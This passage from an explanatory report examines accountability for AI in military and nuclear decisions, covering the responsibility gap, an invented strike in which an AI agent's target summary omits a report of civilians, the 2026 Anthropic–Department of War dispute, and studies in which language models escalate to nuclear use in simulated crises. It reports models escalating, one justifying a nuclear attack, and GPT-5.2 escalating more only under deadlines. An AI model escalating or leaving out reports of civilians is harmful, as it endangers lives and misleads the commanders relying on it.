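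5. The machines can't bear responsibility either, because nobody can meaningfully punish them.
6. So nobody is responsible for those deaths, and using such machines in war is wrong.

Sparrow argues that the programmers are not to blame if they warned the users about the machine's limits, because the users then chose to accept the risk.

A common reply is that someone always decides to deploy the machine, and that control over the deployment is enough for responsibility, which contradicts the second premise. An officer who sends a poorly tested armed robot into a town can't foresee whom it will shoot, but can foresee that it may shoot the wrong person. The reply works well for reckless decisions like this one. It is less convincing if the army tested the robot thoroughly and the officer took a reasonable risk. One could then call a mistaken killing an accident, like a death caused by a bomb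 with a broken fin. Sparrow would answer that the robot chose its target, which a broken fin can't do. Current systems still seem more like a faulty part than a disobedient soldier.

Another reply to the third premise is that commanders already answer for weapons they can't fully predict. A gunner doesn't know where any one shell will land, but firing tables show how widely shells scatter, so a commander can keep the fire a safe distance from a hospital. For this reply to apply to an AI system, commanders need comparable data on the system's errors. Testing a classifier on thousands of realistic images may provide such data, but there may be none for the kind of agent Richard and colleagues describe, whose behaviour changes with its memory and tools.

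A third reply is that states remain liable. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations. This is an objection to the first premise if that premise requires an individual to be responsible. A state can compensate a family and change its procedures even when no single officer was at fault. However, a state can't go to prison, and the family may want to know who made the decision.

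These replies leave a much smaller responsibility gap than Sparrow feared, and it mostly involves systems that nobody can test well. A more common problem with the software now used in headquarters is that several people each contribute a little to a bad decision.

### The missing report

In the earlier invented example of a warehouse where trucks unload crates at night, a patrol reports at 6:40 p.m. that about 30 people who fled the fighting have moved in. The report goes to the civil-military section. At 9 p.m. an AI agent prepares a summary of the target from drone video, intercepted calls and the intelligence section's reports. The summary omits the patrol's report and doesn't mention civilians. A major on the staff passes it on at 9:20, and the division commander approves an attack at 9:35. At 3 a.m. the bombs kill 11 civilians.

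The major didn't know about the patrol's report but did know that the agent chose its own sources. A search for the warehouse's coordinates would have found the report within a minute. If the headquarters required that search, the major failed at an assigned task, and American military law can punish negligent dereliction of duty. If it didn't, much of the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure. The major's responsibility also depends on whether there were three files to check that night or 60.

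The commander knew only what was in the summary, but could have asked when anyone had last looked for civilians and where. The law of war requires those who decide on an attack to take feasible precautions to verify the target. A further check was feasible here because the attack was more than five hours away. The Cove describes a harder case, in which a commander could know much less because there are only 90 seconds to decide on a recommendation from an ally's AI model with a confidence score of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander must first ask whether the ally's targeting standard or Australia's applies, because published Australian doctrine doesn't settle how the law applies to such a recommendation.

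The commander would probably not be criminally liable for the order. At the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to prove that the commander intended to attack civilians or knew that the attack would cause clearly excessive civilian harm. An honest mistake about who was in the building normally rules out both. Command responsibility doesn't apply either, because no subordinate committed a crime. The commander is still accountable to the corps commander, who can order an investigation or remove the commander from the post.

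Small changes to the facts could change these answers. If the chief of staff had warned the commander that the agent had missed civil-military reports three times that month, the commander would have approved the attack despite a known risk. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court probably requires more. If the major had found the patrol's report and hidden it to keep the attack on schedule, the major might have committed a war crime, and investigators would have to ask whether the commander should have known that the major hid reports.

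Investigators should also consider a fourth person, the officer who connected the agent to its databases months earlier. If that officer left out the civil-military reports, neither the agent nor its maker could have done much about the omission. If the agent had access to the report but did not use it, investigators should look at how the army tested the agent and what the agent's supplier knew.

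### Records for an inquiry

Investigators could distinguish between these possibilities only if the headquarters had kept the right records.

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Could the agent have found the patrol's report? | The databases it could search at 9 p.m., and when the report entered each one |
| Did it read the report and leave it out? | A log of its searches, the documents it opened and its drafts |
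| Which system produced the summary? | The model version, instructions, connected tools and stored memory at that moment |
| What did the major check, and how much time was available? | The summary as displayed, the sources the major opened, and the number of files handled on that shift |
| What did the commander know? | The file presented for approval, and any questions and answers |
| Had anyone noticed the fault before? | Test results and fault reports, with the names of those who received them |

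The headquarters has to save these records at the time, because running the agent again later may not reproduce the omission.

The Cove proposes a shorter set of records that a unit could adopt immediately. Before an attack, the operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and a flag for doubtful data. The commander would acknowledge each item aloud before authorising the attack. A review afterwards would record the same details and what anyone did to verify the target. These records would show who relied on which system, but they wouldn't reveal the patrol's report, because they cover only the information the agent used and it missed that report. The article also proposes that the legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence held "independent of the AI". This might have prevented the deaths by giving someone a reason to search the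 reports directly.

### When the supplier sets limits

Suppliers have no place in the chain of command, but their training decisions affect what a model detects, recommends and refuses to do. They can also set terms for its use. American law protects many of them from lawsuits. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a supplier isn't liable for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. It is unclear how this test would apply to a language model, since nobody can specify its behaviour very precisely.

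The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail the 2026 dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic over the terms of use for the company's Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because the company could not enforce them technically or see how the Department used the model. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

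Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company said dropping the limits would contradict its values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Department makes military decisions and offered to help it change suppliers.

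Secretary Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave more specific reasons in a memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, had asked for an approval role in operational decisions, had questioned the use of its technology in an operation, and had become hostile in the press. Michael later said that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

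A real-time exception would give a company employee something close to approval authority without making that employee accountable to any commander, so the Department had good reason to object. A fixed limit is different because commanders know it in advance and can plan around it or use another system. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies. It also noted that Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question.

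On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's terms. Otherwise, the Department would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The Department formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that they were "very close here".

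Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts under different laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the second ruling.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | Section 3252, on the risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, with a broader definition of risk |
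| Result | For Anthropic | For the Department |
| Main reasoning | There was no articulable basis to expect sabotage, and the government had punished Anthropic for its speech without due process | A supplier can pose a risk without bad motives, and the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its speech |

The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it. For now,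 the Department can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, although the California court has ruled the other designation and the wider bans unlawful.

The courts also considered how much control a supplier keeps after delivering a model. According to the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model on the Department's systems, and the Department and cloud providers test each new version before use. The government eventually stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere in real time and argued instead that it might supply a "poisoned" update. The appeals court found this argument more persuasive, since the Department can't keep using AI systems that are "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quotes it. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.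 Changing suppliers may therefore give the Department a company it trusts more, but the Department will still depend on that company's training decisions.

On 1 May the Department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, that allow "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (2026). These terms simplify accountability in one respect, because the supplier has no say in which lawful operations use its model, but they don't make the model more reliable. If a commander used a model for a task its maker had warned it could not do, the warning would be evidence that the commander could have foreseen a failure. Sparrow makes a similar point about programmers who disclose a machine's limits.

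A change of supplier also affects what commanders can know about their systems. The Cove cites the dispute in arguing that Australia should specify when a change of model requires a new legal review of a decision-support system. If the division in the warehouse example had replaced its agent's model the week before the attack, the commander might have been relying on test results for the old model.

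## Nuclear command

Armed forces delegate approval of most attacks, but governments reserve the decision to use nuclear weapons for their most senior leaders. In the United States, only the President can authorise their use.

### From warning to launch

The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) describes how the US President would order a nuclear launch. If satellites or radars report an attack, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other military leaders, who assess the attack and explain the options. The President can choose a prepared war plan from the "football", a case that a military aide always keeps nearby, or ask Strategic Command for a new plan if there is time. The President then confirms his or her identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit", and sends the order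 to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, which carries it out.

The US President can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Officers may refuse an unlawful order, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the President. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is outside the chain of command, as in other operations.

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that a President who wanted to retaliate before the warheads landed would have less than ten minutes to decide. The President can also wait to retaliate, because US submarines would probably survive the attack. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral, argues that an explicit option to delay would make everyone safer. Defenders of prompt launch reply that having both options strengthens deterrence, and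 that a President would be unlikely to treat an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack.

Nobody below the President may act alone, and the safeguards that enforce this can stop a rogue officer but not a President who gives a reckless order. The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. In a missile launch centre, two officers check the order against sealed codes and turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Many weapons also have coded locks, called permissive action links, which stop a crew from arming them without a code from higher command.

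Less is public about Russia and China. Under Russian doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases like the president's, but outsiders don't know whether the president needs either of them to launch. In China, the Central Military Commission holds the authority, and Xi Jinping has the final say. China long kept most of its warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime, which made it difficult to launch them without authorisation but also impossible to launch them quickly. The Pentagon believes that China now keeps some missiles ready and is working towards launching on warning of an attack.

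### The always/never dilemma

All these arrangements try to solve a problem that the political scientist Peter Feaver described and Narang (2020) summarises. States need nuclear weapons to be usable whenever they want them and never otherwise. Positive control serves the first aim and negative control the second, and each makes the other harder to achieve.

Suppose a submarine can't fire without a code from the capital. A rogue captain can't start a war, but an enemy who destroys the capital may also stop the submarine from firing back. If the crew keeps the code on board, the submarine can still retaliate, but the government has to trust the crew not to fire without orders.

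Advance delegation favours "always". In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the President. In Britain, each prime minister instead writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues that states that let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis risk unintended escalation, even if neither side crosses a red line. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority*, Narang says that all states hand over the ability to use the weapons at some point, whoever has the formal authority. A government that mounts warheads on mobile missiles and sends the codes to the crews gives them the ability to launch, even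 if it forbids them to.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, partly automated this transfer. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls it a "fast and automated system" for launching nuclear weapons, but in the more detailed accounts that former Soviet officers gave after the Cold War, the system relied on people. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and communication with the general staff was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

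If those accounts are right, the machine determined when authority passed to the officers, who then decided whether to fire. This greatly strengthened "always", at some risk to "never", because faulty sensors and a communications failure could have left the decision to a few isolated people. But Perimeter could also have helped prevent a mistaken launch, since leaders who were sure of retaliation after their deaths had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. A Russian general said in 2011 that the system was still on duty, but outsiders can't check how it works now.

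### Where AI could enter

According to the Congressional Research Service, the American nuclear command and communications network consists of perhaps 250 systems, many of which the Pentagon is replacing. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, though some nuclear work continues, for example on the network's cybersecurity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI is entering nuclear systems before the necessary safeguards exist. These claims are compatible, because even slow adoption can happen faster than safeguards are developed.

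The effects depend on where the AI goes.

| Place | What AI might do | Effect on the leader's time | Effect on the leader's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Combine satellite and radar data and filter out false signals | Could add a minute or two | Clearer, but may hide disagreement between sensors |
| Planning | Draft new options and estimate casualties | Saves time mainly when no prepared plan fits | More options, with estimates that nobody can check in time |
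| Communications | Route messages around damage and detect intruders | Protects the time available | Unchanged, unless the software also summarises messages |
| Advice | Predict the enemy's reaction and rank the options | May shorten the discussion | Adds an opinion whose basis is hard to question |
| Launch | Release weapons without a human order | Leaves no decision to make | No longer matters |

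Early warning is the part of nuclear command where AI is most likely to make a difference soon. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that warning systems are already semi-automated and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Even a large gain in accuracy could leave most alarms false, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system detects every attack, a real attack occurs once every 1,000 years, and a false alarm occurs once every ten years. Only one of the 101 alarms in 1,000 years is real, so each alarm has about a 1% chance of being genuine. If AI eliminates nine-tenths of the false alarms, that chance rises to about 9%. A leader should still doubt the alarm, but may find that harder when the system gives a false one only once a century.

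The United States looks for confirmation of an attack from two different kinds of sensor, usually satellites and radars. Requiring several sensors to agree adds little protection against false alarms if one AI model interprets all the data.

### The false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to report to his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warnings.

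Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from certain. He drew on knowledge that the warning system lacked, namely how a nuclear war would probably begin. He also doubted the system itself, which is the opposite of automation bias.

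Petrov spared Soviet leaders from having to decide whether to launch at a time when relations were very tense, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. But the popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war goes too far. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation.

Petrov's reasoning would have failed in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command. The computers displayed a massive Soviet attack with a plausible number of missiles. Officers recognised the error because the satellites and radars showed nothing, so independent information mattered more than intuition in this case.

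These incidents are good evidence that people can catch a machine's errors, but weak evidence of how well people judge alarms. Every alarm of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed all of them without thinking would have a perfect record. Software could also apply Petrov's rule about the number of missiles if its designers thought to include it, but a general readiness to doubt the system when something seems odd is much harder to program.

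### Language models in simulated crises

AI advice to leaders is harder to test than early warning, so researchers have had language models play national leaders in simulated crises. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models that are now obsolete, running each model ten times in each of three scenarios. In each run, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions.

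All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in at most about 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, and once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three more recent models, though newer ones have since surpassed them too. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

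| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games) |

No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 escalated more under time pressure, reaching the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A developer who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was.

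The study's best-known figure may overstate nuclear use. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but the paper counts every action at or above a certain level as use, and two of the actions above that level are only threats. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the 95% as threats.

The simulation also included random accidents, which raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents, and only Gemini chose one deliberately. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the totals count the accidents as the models' actions. Payne explains this in the text, but a reader who sees only the totals could easily be misled.

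A more basic problem is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. One scenario included the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction", so a model that used nuclear weapons in that scenario was partly following its instructions.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found some support for this explanation. In their game, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times and let the models write their own moves, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave.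 I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead suspect the training data, because published writing on strategy covers threats far more than accepting defeat. They add that such games are evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave.

Models chose nuclear use much less often in a different test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, five times each. In crisis scenarios every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, though the rate of nuclear threats ranged from 8% to 22%. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect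 real differences in policy. The study had no human answers for comparison.

Nuclear use was nearly universal in one design and rare in another, and neither result predicts what AI would do in a real crisis. The inconsistency is more useful to know about, because a President with eight minutes to decide might hear one confident recommendation and never learn that the same model would have recommended the opposite if asked again. Staff could ask the model the same question many times beforehand and report the range of answers, but only for crises they had foreseen.

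### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for human control over these decisions, which Scharre and Depp call a "valuable first step". The Trump-Xi talks of November 2026 produced no known text that goes further.

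The pledges differ in how much they cover. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of the actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision. A warning system that ran entirely on AI would seem to break the 2022 promise but not the Biden-Xi statement, as long as a person gave the final order. Perimeter could also satisfy the Biden-Xi wording, because it has officers in the bunker.

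None of these pledges provides for inspection. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not what software its command centres run, and a government could replace that software soon after inspectors left. Outsiders can only check whether what a state has published is consistent with its laws and doctrine.

The promise about launch may hold anyway, because few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. They have much less reason to keep AI out of warning and advice, where it offers speed and seems to leave them in charge. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the general principle into operational safeguards. One such agreement could require countries to send satellite and radar warnings to a leader through separate software and to show any disagreement between them. Each country could adopt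 that rule and test it in its own fail-safe reviews, even if it couldn't prove this to the others.
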